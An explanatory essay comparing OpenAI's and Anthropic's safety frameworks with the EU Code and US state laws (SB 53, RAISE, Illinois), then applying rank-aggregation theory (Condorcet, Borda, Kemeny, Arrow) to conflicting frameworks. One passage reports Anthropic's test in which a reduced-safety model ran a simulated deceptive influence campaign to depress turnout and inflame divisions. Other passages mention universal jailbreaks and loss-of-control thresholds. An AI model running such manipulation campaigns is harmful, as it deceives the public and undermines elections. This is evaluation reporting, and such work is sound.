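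OpenAI also has its own scale, with thresholds called High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, if outsiders will use the model, safeguards against misuse. OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical rating.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting its safety policy, and its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. In September, OpenAI released Astra, its first model rated Critical, with stronger protections.

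OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model received the rating because, given suitable tools and access, it can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without human direction at each stage. Tier 3 for cyber offence in the newer document has almost the same definition. Readers therefore need a small crosswalk between two documents from the same company, and a new definition of "Critical" could make that crosswalk invalid.

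### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its December announcement, Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework covered cyber offence, CBRN threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation to the description. It probably took this risk from the EU Code, since California's law doesn't list it.

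Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has defined tiers for manipulation, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

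Anthropic tested for these abilities by telling a version of the model with reduced safety training to run a campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media platforms. In one scenario the model tried to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tried to inflame divisions within a country. On the hardest setting its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2.

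Anthropic nevertheless classified the result as inconclusive. The scores were near the test's maximum, and Claude simulated the targets, so the test couldn't show whether real people would come to trust the model or keep their new beliefs. These are good reasons to doubt the result, but they don't settle how to treat the model in the meantime. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it couldn't rule that out. The same practice would have put Anthropic's model in Tier 2. Anthropic says it is strengthening its safeguards while it develops a better test.

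Anthropic's voluntary policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is older and narrower. Version 3.4 has been in effect since 8 July. It sets four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each one, a table shows what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

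| Risk | OpenAI, legal document | OpenAI, voluntary policy (2025) | Anthropic, legal document | Anthropic, voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Three tiers | Tracked | Covered | Two thresholds |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Part of CBRN, threat models still in development | Under research | Covered | No threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | Tracked | Covered | No threshold |
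| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Not tracked | Two tiers | No threshold |
| Loss of control or misalignment | Three tiers, mostly provisional | Long-range autonomy under research | Covered | One threshold |
| AI that improves AI | Part of loss of control | Tracked | Not listed separately | One threshold |

A company can still study a risk for which it has set no threshold. Anthropic studies cybersecurity outside the voluntary policy, and its system card has a full chapter on it. A company can also use one round of testing for both documents, as happened with the models released in September.

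### Why keep them apart?

A separate voluntary policy lets a company use the definitions it finds most useful. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and keeps the statutory definitions in its compliance documents. A cyberattack that did $2 billion of damage would exceed SB 53's threshold but might not be catastrophic in Anthropic's sense. If the company used the legal definition everywhere, its policy would have to cover many more events, and the worst ones might get less attention.

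The voluntary policy can also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were small, but others revised the threshold for new biological weapons and gave an independent trust more power over external reviews. Anthropic could have revised a legal document as often, but it would have had to check every change against several laws.

Ambitious goals are another reason to keep separate documents. SB 53 makes a company's published policy enforceable, so lawyers have a reason to keep anything the company might fail to do out of the legal document. Anthropic sets such goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it describes as public goals and not "hard commitments". If Anthropic had used a single document, it could well have included fewer of these goals.

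The disadvantage is that a company can more easily withdraw a voluntary promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised delays only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors or when all of them have strong safety measures. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. The argument is serious, and Anthropic made the change openly. But two months earlier, it had praised SB 53 for preventing companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, and the commitment to pause was in the document it calls voluntary.

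A company with two documents also has to keep them consistent. OpenAI promises to assess its legal document at least once every 12 months, which may be too slow if the voluntary policy changes after a single incident. It also promises to publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. This helps outsiders, who can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker commitment without a change log, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out.

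In the same study, every company assessed scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because the policies relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". OpenAI's newer document only partly corrects this, because it gives figures for severe harm but not for the probability at which the risk of such harm stops being "acceptable".

### An example written for the Code

In August 2025, before either company had published its legal document, METR (2025) released an example safety policy for other developers to adapt. The policy drew first on the EU Code and then on common company practice. It has the same four risk categories as OpenAI's document and adds a step for identifying other systemic risks that a particular model might pose. OpenAI lists only the four categories that its definition "currently addresses". The extra step matters because, in the 2025 study, most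 companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

METR's example also connects risks to controls more directly than OpenAI's legal document does. For each risk, METR defines tiers of capability and describes the safeguards that each tier requires. OpenAI's document also defines tiers but describes safeguards mostly in general terms, as measures suited to the model and how people will use it. METR's example does not specify which safeguards a developer should build first.

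METR's method follows the Code's cycle of assessing risks and adding safeguards. Under it, a company judges each risk separately and then judges the overall risk. The overall judgement is difficult because it combines, for example, the chance of a biological attack with the chance of large-scale manipulation. But the company only has to decide whether the total is acceptable, so it doesn't have to rank the four risks.

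The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) also compares the Code's measures with the practices of eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its decision-making row groups two of the Code's rules, one on whether to proceed with a model and one on assigning responsibility for risk. This helps readers find related passages, but a company could assign responsibility clearly and still have no rule for when to stop. The November 2025 table uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote three months later.

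### Priorities with reasons

None of these documents ranks all its risks or controls. OpenAI ranks tiers within each category but not across categories, so Tier 2 for cyber offence isn't necessarily as dangerous as Tier 2 for biological weapons. OpenAI's document lists encryption of model weights first among its security measures, but nothing indicates that the order reflects priority. OpenAI says it allocates security resources according to risk, but it doesn't publish the criteria.

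OpenAI does give a reason for one priority within the CBRN category. It evaluates biological capabilities first because biological threats are potentially more severe. It builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and explains that a nuclear weapon also requires fissile material, special equipment and classified knowledge. A developer could use these reasons to decide which team of specialists to hire first. But these reasons only cover threats within one category, so they don't help a developer decide whether the next hire should test for biological weapons or protect the model weights.

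OpenAI prefers monitoring for manipulation after release to testing for it beforehand. It gives little argument for this preference in the document, but a plausible one is that an influence campaign may involve hundreds of accounts that each ask the model for something harmless. Anthropic's simulated campaign is some evidence that testing before release is useful too, even if the results are hard to interpret.

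Anthropic gives fuller reasons for evaluating only AI research for now, although its threshold for automated research could also apply to energy, robotics or weapons development. It argues that current models are likely to be strongest in AI research, that progress there is easier to assess, and that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner. Someone could accept the last reason and reject the first two, since ease of measurement may justify testing an area first but doesn't show that its risk is greater.

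Anthropic sets out the sequence of its safety work in the Roadmap, not in either of its two main documents. The company says that publishing goals helps it find resources for work that might otherwise lose out to commercial priorities. In April 2026, it reported that it had met two of these goals by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing a report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects.

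Anthropic's voluntary policy used to require comprehensive testing every three months. The company found that this pushed staff towards frequent tests and left less of their scarce specialist time for thorough tests and better methods, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months.

Anthropic has also argued against fixed lists of controls. Earlier versions of its policy specified the controls for each safety level, but Anthropic now considers this "overly rigid" for future models. It would rather specify what a developer has to demonstrate and let the developer choose the controls. For example, a developer might have to show that small groups will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. This approach makes sense while the technology is changing quickly, but Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts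 as a good demonstration. A ranking of controls made for one model might also be wrong for the next.

Anthropic's reasoning in the changelog implies that resistance to jailbreaks mattered more than protection from insiders. In May 2025, the company stopped requiring its security standard for that generation of models to withstand sophisticated insiders. It was concerned that many people would gain access to a model without safeguards, and it judged that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft of the weights. It also judged that the few employees able to steal the weights didn't significantly change the risk.

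The conclusion depends on what the model can do. For models that could automate AI research, the current policy recommends that developers protect against malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The EU Code's security goal generally covers insiders at much lower capability levels, so a signatory that finds Anthropic's 2025 argument convincing still needs to protect against them.

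## Which framework yields when two conflict

A company can comply with most frontier AI rules at once, and it only needs to know which rule prevails when two conflict. Lawyers traditionally resolve such conflicts with three principles: a higher law prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), a specific rule over a general one (*lex specialis*), and a later rule over an earlier one (*lex posterior*). Each principle has a rationale, so a company that follows them isn't choosing arbitrarily. But the principles can conflict with one another, and they only work within a single legal system.

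### Rank, detail and date

The higher law prevails because a lower body has only the powers that the higher law leaves it. SB 53, in the copy that AGORA publishes, is in the middle of this hierarchy. It yields to federal law that preempts, or displaces, state law on the same subject. It also overrides any rule that a Californian city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a San Francisco order requiring developers to report incidents within a day would have no effect.

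A specific rule takes precedence over a general one because its drafters were probably thinking of the case at hand. California's Public Records Act generally lets anyone request documents from a state agency, but SB 53 exempts the incident reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services. A rival company therefore can't use the general law to get them.

A later rule prevails because a legislature may change its own laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the 2025 version and replaces it with a new text, so a company that prepared for the old text has to check its work against the new one.

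In these examples, the legislature wrote the answer into the statute. When it doesn't, the traditional rules may give different answers. Suppose that in 2028 California passes a general law opening all state documents about AI to the public, without mentioning SB 53. The rule that the later law prevails would make incident reports public, while the rule that the more specific law prevails would keep them secret under SB 53. Courts tend to preserve the older, specific law unless there is clear evidence that the legislature meant to repeal it.

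Conflicts between frameworks of different legal rank are easier to resolve, because the higher law normally wins even if it is older and more general. The EU Code is newer than the AI Act and more detailed about security, but following the Code would not excuse a company's breach of the Act.

The rule that the more specific law prevails works best when one law's scope falls entirely within the other's. The Code's retention duty and the GDPR overlap only in part, because the GDPR is more specific about personal data and the Code is more specific about AI incidents. The GDPR prevails in that case because it outranks the Code, which is voluntary. If two statutes of equal rank overlapped in this way, neither would be more specific.

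A legislature can also depart from the usual order, in which a statute ranks above a contract. SB 53 doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If such a contract barred a developer from telling anyone outside the federal government about incidents with a certain model, the developer wouldn't have to report them to California. The Illinois law has no such clause, so in Illinois the developer would have to argue that federal law itself overrides the duty to report.

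### When a company's promise gains legal force

Most people would put the law above a company's voluntary policy, with good reason, since a company can rewrite its own policy but can't use it to release itself from a legal duty.

SB 53 complicates this ordering because it makes a published policy enforceable. Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy. Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". New York and Illinois have similar provisions, with a maximum of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one, though the Illinois duty to have a policy begins only in 2028. In all three states, only the Attorney General can bring a case,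 so a member of the public who notices a developer violating its policy can only report it.

SB 53 doesn't require outsiders to test a model. But a company can be fined under the law if its published policy promises four weeks of outside testing for every new model and it releases one after only a week. A competitor that made no such promise could release its model with no outside testing without being fined for it.

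Such a promise therefore outranks the NIST framework or a customer's wishes. If it conflicts with another statute, the company has two legal duties, and "law before policy" doesn't settle which comes first. The company can, however, amend its policy to remove the conflict. SB 53 allows it 30 days to publish a material change but doesn't specify which version binds it in the meantime, so it would be safer to publish the change before acting on it.

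It is also unclear whether this legal force extends to the older policies that OpenAI and Anthropic keep separate from the documents they wrote for SB 53. The statute defines a frontier AI framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits that description. Anthropic could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has designated a different document. That reading seems more natural, since a developer has to publish "a" framework covering ten specified subjects, but the definition leaves room for dispute.

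A second provision applies whichever document is official. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, except statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that advertised a safeguard it knew it didn't have could be fined even if the claim appeared only in its voluntary policy.

### Recognition in place of ranking

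Legislators can avoid some conflicts by letting compliance with one framework count as compliance with another. Nobody then has to decide which framework takes precedence. Someone still has to judge whether the two are similar enough, which is the matching problem again, but companies can rely on an official answer.

The AI Act uses this approach for harmonised standards. These standards will create a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities have to treat a company that follows one as compliant unless they can show otherwise. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a cybersecurity standard would not show that a company meets the human oversight requirements.

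The Code has a weaker effect than a harmonised standard. Following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, and a provider of general-purpose models may rely on it only until a harmonised standard is available. The Act ranks above every method of showing compliance, including the standards and the Code, and a provider can choose among these methods without ranking them.

The California, New York and Illinois laws apply the same idea in their clauses on equivalent federal rules, mentioned earlier under incident reports. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a comparison of the three clauses by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the procedure they share.

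1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements, or stricter.
2. A developer that wants to use it files a declaration with the agency. This is called an election, and it is optional.
3. The state then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it has violated state law.

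The states differ in how much a developer can replace in this way.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an election can cover | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act, including the safety policy and audits |
| Who judges equivalence | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, in consultation with the Attorney General |
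| Must the agency designate a rule? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes, at least one |

Illinois defers the most to a federal rule but also sets the strictest conditions for doing so. A single federal rule has to match the state's incident reporting, its approach to catastrophic risk and its independent audits. The act requires the agency to designate at least one rule that meets these conditions, but it doesn't address what happens if none does.

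Each state judges equivalence for itself, so California could accept a federal rule that New York rejects. In a proposal for federal legislation, Anthropic (2026) suggests a 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, the same as California's. New York would have to decide whether 15 days is substantially equivalent to its own 72 hours, and it is hard to see how it could be.

An election can also leave a developer worse off. Suppose a federal rule sets a deadline of 48 hours, a developer elects to follow it in New York, and its report arrives after 60 hours. The report would have been on time under New York's ordinary rule, but the developer has broken state law by missing the federal deadline.

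### Federal preemption

Congress could remove many of these complications by preempting the state laws. Supporters argue that one national rule would spare companies from following several similar ones, and that a few large states shouldn't set the terms for a product sold everywhere. The Trump administration adds that burdensome rules could make the United States lose its lead over China. The administration's executive order of December 2025, as CSIS recounts, created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order can't repeal a state statute by itself, so the administration needs either Congress or the courts. The national law that the White House recommended in March 2026 would displace future state laws as well as existing ones.

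CSIS argues for letting the states continue legislating. It describes them as test beds, where the most demanding proposals failed and more modest ones became law, and says Congress can learn from the results. A federal law that displaced state laws and put little in their place would also leave developers with fewer binding duties than they have now. Anthropic takes a similar view. It would accept preemption only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own proposal, and only for the functions that Congress expressly took over. Anthropic is an interested party, and its test uses its own proposal as the benchmark.

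Neither side rules out a national standard. They mostly disagree about how much it must contain before it overrides state laws, and whether states may still set stricter rules afterwards. People who think the present risks are modest will worry more about duplicated paperwork, while people who expect severe harm soon will worry more about a gap in regulation.

Courts can also find preemption that Congress didn't spell out, for instance when a company can't obey both laws or when a state law obstructs the purpose of a federal one. Morrison Foerster thinks the equivalence clauses make this less likely, because a developer can satisfy both governments by following the federal rule. The clauses only partly address the case for uniformity, since state officials still decide which federal rules count as equivalent.

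The administration may not sue. The law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) describes the Illinois law as more burdensome than the administration appears to want, mainly because of its audits, but calls the prospect of a challenge "far from clear" given the White House's changing position on AI.

If a federal law preempted SB 53 without imposing a similar duty, a developer's published policy would lose the legal force that SB 53 gave it. The company could then rank that policy below every binding law, as it did before 2026.

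### A framework that outsiders can't read

One existing federal document might matter here. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their models before release. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

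Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the text. The government produced 132 pages of records in September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the government refused to hand over another 30 records, despite a September agreement with the non-profit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

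Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of the withheld records. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, information protected by other statutes, and privileged internal documents. Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a detailed description of how the government tests for dangerous abilities could help someone evade the tests.

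Still, an outsider can't place the framework in any ordering. To apply the three traditional rules, a lawyer needs to know a document's legal authority, scope and date, and only the date is public. Protect Democracy also requested records on the legal authority but didn't get them. A company that has seen the text can privately compare it with its other duties, but it may be unable to explain the result to anyone else. The secrecy is also a problem for the states' equivalence clauses, because an agency can't properly designate a guidance document it hasn't read.

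A developer also can't rank the framework by the word "voluntary" alone. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government is in practice running a licensing system. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, and OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. But the June order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement. Export controls are binding law, so a developer should rank an order under them above its own policy, however it ranks the framework.

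### Between the EU and the United States

The traditional rules assume a shared legal system with a common source of authority and common courts. No legislature or court stands above both the EU and the United States on these questions. The RAISE Act therefore doesn't displace the AI Act by being newer, and the Code's detailed rule on incident reports doesn't displace an American secrecy law by being more specific. European and American courts would each apply their own law, and would be right to do so within their own systems.

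The size of the penalties doesn't determine which duty prevails when the AI Act and SB 53 conflict. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could face a fine of up to $300 million under the AI Act, against $1 million per violation under SB 53, so it has more reason to fear the European fine. But if California raised its maximum to $400 million, a company that ranked the duties by penalty would have to reverse its order, although neither duty had changed.

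Recognition could help, because a legislature can accept a foreign rule without ranking its own law below it. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would do this. It would shield developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a report on each model. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which covers codes of practice. The bill would also accept compliance with another state's similar framework.

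But Illinois can only decide what counts in Illinois. The EU would not have to accept an Illinois protocol, and recognition wouldn't resolve a direct contradiction, such as an incident report that one side requires and the other forbids. A company could resolve every such case by always putting the same side first, which rank aggregation theory calls a "dictatorship". This rule would be consistent and easy to follow, but the company would need a reason for choosing that side, and neither legal system can provide one that the other has to accept.

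## Combining rankings from several frameworks

A company could combine the rankings of all its frameworks into one, instead of always putting the same legal system first. This is called *rank aggregation*. The theory comes from the study of elections, with frameworks as the voters and controls as the candidates. The examples here use invented rankings because real frameworks give only weak signals of priority. These examples show whether better-drafted frameworks, each with a complete ranking of controls, would solve the problem.

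### A majority that goes round in a circle

Suppose three frameworks rank three controls by importance.

| Place | Framework X | Framework Y | Framework Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Weight security | Evaluations | Incident reporting |
| Second | Evaluations | Incident reporting | Weight security |
| Third | Incident reporting | Weight security | Evaluations |

The obvious method is to compare two controls at a time and put the one that most frameworks rank higher first. Frameworks X and Z rank weight security above evaluations, and X and Y rank evaluations above incident reporting. Weight security should therefore come above incident reporting, but Y and Z rank it below. The combined ranking contradicts itself even though each framework's own ranking is consistent. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785.

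Running the comparisons as a knockout tournament hides the problem because it produces a winner that depends on which pair is compared first. If the company compares weight security with evaluations first, weight security wins but then loses to incident reporting. If it compares evaluations with incident reporting first, evaluations win but then lose to weight security. The company has no reason to start with one pair rather than another.

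### Borda: points for each place

Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, proposed counting points. In the *Borda count*, a control gets one point from each framework for every control ranked below it. If there are m controls and rᵢ(a) is the place of control a in framework i, its score is

B(a) = Σᵢ (m − rᵢ(a))

Weight security gets two points from X, none from Y and one from Z, for a total of three. Evaluations and incident reporting also get three points each, so all three controls tie. The tie is fair, since each control comes first once, second once and third once. The company can break it with a reason from outside the three rankings or by tossing a coin.

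The Borda count does worse in some cases where it produces a winner. Suppose three frameworks rank weight security first, evaluations second and documentation third, while two others rank evaluations first, documentation second and weight security third. With two points for each first place and one for each second, evaluations score seven and weight security scores six, so the Borda count puts evaluations first even though three of the five frameworks put weight security first.

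| Control | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 3 × 1 | 2 × 2 | 7 |
| Weight security | 3 × 2 | 2 × 0 | 6 |
| Documentation | 3 × 0 | 2 × 1 | 2 |

Evaluations beat weight security by 7 points to 6. If the company then removes documentation, which came last, the result reverses and weight security wins by 3 points to 2, even though no framework's ranking of the two has changed.

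The reversal happens because the Borda count treats the number of places between two controls as a measure of how much more important one is. Two frameworks rank documentation between evaluations and weight security, which doubles the gap between them. If a drafter split documentation into two items, evaluations' lead over weight security would grow from 7–6 to 12–9. The Borda count therefore fails two of the five tests for arbitrary choices, the ones for adding an unrelated control and for splitting a requirement.

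Such reversals also happen with real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied HELM MMLU, which measures the accuracy, speed and answer length of language models in 57 subjects. They treated each metric as a voter and each model as a candidate. In high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third of fifteen models and GPT-3.5 fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all fifteen but fairly fast, moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Reversals of this kind occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

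A method with this weakness is also open to manipulation. In an election, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its main rival last, even if the voter doesn't think the rival is the worst candidate. The drafters of a statute are unlikely to try this, but the company decides which controls go on the list. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, warn that a designer can change the order of two options by adding, removing or altering a third. A manager who wanted to postpone expensive security work could move it down the ranking by adding a few paperwork controls.

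### Kemeny: the fewest disagreements

The *Kemeny ranking* is the order that disagrees least with the rankings put in. To measure how far apart two rankings are, one counts the pairs of controls that they put in opposite order. If d(r, rᵢ) is that number for a candidate order r and framework i, the Kemeny ranking is the r that makes this sum smallest:

K(r) = Σᵢ d(r, rᵢ)

John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proposed a short list of properties that a distance between rankings should have, and proved that only this distance has them all (recounted in Hochbaum and Moreno-Centeno, 2021, *Joint aggregation of cardinal and ordinal evaluations*). A pair of items that is tied in one ranking but not in the other counts as half a disagreement.

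In the first example, X's order has two disagreements with Y and two with Z, for a total of four. The orders of Y and Z also total four, and the other three possible orders total five. Kemeny's method therefore leaves three of the six orders tied.

The Kemeny ranking works better in the documentation example. Putting weight security first, evaluations second and documentation third gives four disagreements, and every other order gives at least five. Weight security stays ahead of evaluations when documentation is removed. Whenever the majorities form a consistent order, that order is the Kemeny ranking.

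When the majorities form a cycle, Kemeny's method has to go against at least one of them, and it can then produce reversals too. Suppose seven frameworks rank the controls from the first example, two in X's order, three in Y's and two in Z's. Y's order is the Kemeny ranking because it has eight disagreements, while every other order has at least ten. It puts evaluations first and weight security last, although four of the seven frameworks put weight security above evaluations. If the company drops incident reporting, only those two controls remain, so the majority decides their order and weight security moves ahead.

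The Kemeny ranking can also be hard to compute. Three controls can be ordered in 6 ways, ten in about 3.6 million, and the 42 controls of the *Unified Control Framework* in about 10⁵¹. Good algorithms don't need to check every order, but deciding whether some order has at most a given number of disagreements is *NP-complete*. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves such a problem quickly for every long list, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

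Three frameworks are enough to make the problem hard. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that it is NP-complete for four rankings and every larger even number, and asked about three. Peters (2026) proved in July that it is also NP-hard for three, in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the central step of the proof. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) reaches the same result. It also shows that when several orders tie for the fewest disagreements, deciding whether all of them put one given control before another is probably harder still, which matters more to a compliance officer.

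These results concern the worst cases, and the hard cases constructed in that paper all contain majority cycles. Without a cycle, a company with 42 controls only has to count the majority in each of 861 pairs. The ties are a bigger obstacle than computing time, because a faster computer would still find three equally good orders in the first example.

### Arrow's theorem

Pairwise majority can produce a cycle, and the Borda and Kemeny methods can reverse two controls because of a third. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings avoids every such fault. His theorem concerns a fixed, finite group of voters, each of whom ranks the same alternatives, possibly with ties. With frameworks as the voters, the conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) become:

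- *Unrestricted domain*: the method gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Unanimity* (also called weak Pareto): if every framework puts A strictly above B, so does the merged ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the merged order of A and B depends only on how each framework orders A and B.
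- *No dictator*: there is no framework whose strict rankings always appear in the merged ranking, whatever the other frameworks contain.

The theorem states that if there are more than two controls, no method meets all five conditions.

A common proof assumes the first four and then finds the dictator.

1. Suppose every framework puts weight security either first or last. Then the merged ranking must also put it first or last. If it didn't, some control, say evaluations, would be level with weight security or above it, and another, say incident reporting, would be level with it or below. Now let every framework move incident reporting above evaluations. This doesn't change how either compares with weight security, so by independence evaluations are still at least level with incident reporting. But unanimity now puts incident reporting above evaluations, a contradiction.
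2. Start with weight security last in every framework, and therefore last in the merged ranking. Move it to first place in one framework after another. By the end it is first in the merged ranking, and step 1 rules out any place in between. It must therefore jump from last to first when one particular framework, P, changes.
3. Let P rank evaluations first, weight security second and incident reporting third. Leave weight security first in the frameworks that changed before P and last in those after it. Each framework orders evaluations and weight security as it did just before P changed, so the merged ranking puts evaluations above weight security. Each orders weight security and incident reporting as it did just after, so weight security comes above incident reporting. Evaluations therefore come above incident reporting, however the other frameworks order those two.
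4. Repeat the argument with incident reporting as the control that moves. Some framework must decide the order of weight security and evaluations. It has to be P, since P's change in step 2 reversed that order while every other framework stayed the same. The same reasoning covers the remaining pairs, so P is a dictator.

D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, takes a more direct approach, using a procedure that finds a set of rankings leading to a contradiction for any rule without a dictator. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), D'Antoni proved this for rankings without ties, and Livson and Prokopenko later extended the result to Arrow's full theorem. The theorem therefore generalises Condorcet's cycle in a precise sense.

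### Which conditions suit frameworks?

Arrow's conditions describe what many people want from a vote among citizens, but a company merging frameworks may have good reason to drop one of those conditions.

Unanimity is the hardest requirement to give up. If every framework ranks weight security above documentation, a merged list that reversed them would need a justification from outside the frameworks, such as a new kind of attack that appeared after they were all written. The frameworks also have to rank controls by the same criterion. If one puts weight security first because theft is dangerous and another because the work takes longest, the matching order doesn't mean that both rank it as most important.

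Independence is more controversial in elections than it may be for frameworks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the political scientist Gerry Mackie's example of the 2000 American presidential election, where independence would make voters' opinions of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether they collectively ranked Al Gore above George W. Bush, although Nader was a real candidate. Voters' views of a third candidate might be some evidence of how strongly they feel about the other two. The number of controls between two others in a framework is much weaker evidence, since it depends partly on how finely the drafters divided their text. A company therefore has good reason to want independence, which counts against the Borda count.

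Arrow's ban on dictators is the easiest of his conditions to question, because frameworks do not have equal claims the way citizens do. Hall and colleagues note that treating everyone alike may be inappropriate when some have a higher priority fixed in advance. A company could follow binding law first, use the EU Code to break ties, and use voluntary standards to break any that remain. This meets all of Arrow's other conditions. Legal force justifies this rule when controls are ordered by precedence, but using such a rule to order them by importance would require the first framework to have better evidence than the rest.

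Arrow's definition of a dictator is also broader than the word suggests. If a third state always copied either California's rankings or New York's, it would be on the winning side of every majority vote among the three. It would therefore count as a dictator, even though it only copied other states.

Giving each framework authority over its own subject can also fail. Under this arrangement, a security standard might set the order of security controls and a testing code the order of tests. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that such an arrangement can conflict with unanimity, the requirement that the combined ordering keep any ranking on which all the frameworks agree.

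| Place | Security standard | Testing code |
|---|---|---|
| First | Outside tests | Access limits |
| Second | Encryption | Internal tests |
| Third | Access limits | Outside tests |
| Fourth | Internal tests | Encryption |

The standard ranks encryption above access limits, and the code ranks internal tests above outside tests. Both frameworks rank access limits above internal tests and outside tests above encryption, so the combined ranking is circular. To produce a single ordering, the company would have to overrule either a framework on the subject it specializes in or a ranking that both frameworks share.

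A company could also stop requiring a complete ranking. However, it isn't enough to let pairs tie without requiring ties to be transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this adds only *oligarchies*, methods in which each member of a chosen group has a veto. *Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) proves a similar result for a much wider range of structures than rankings. If every framework belongs to the oligarchy, the company keeps only the comparisons that no framework disputes and leaves the other pairs open.

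Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to combine grades instead of rankings. If an odd number of frameworks each labelled every control "essential", "important" or "useful", the company could sort the controls by their median grade. This method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and adding a control doesn't change the other controls' grades. It works only if a grade such as "essential" means much the same in each framework.

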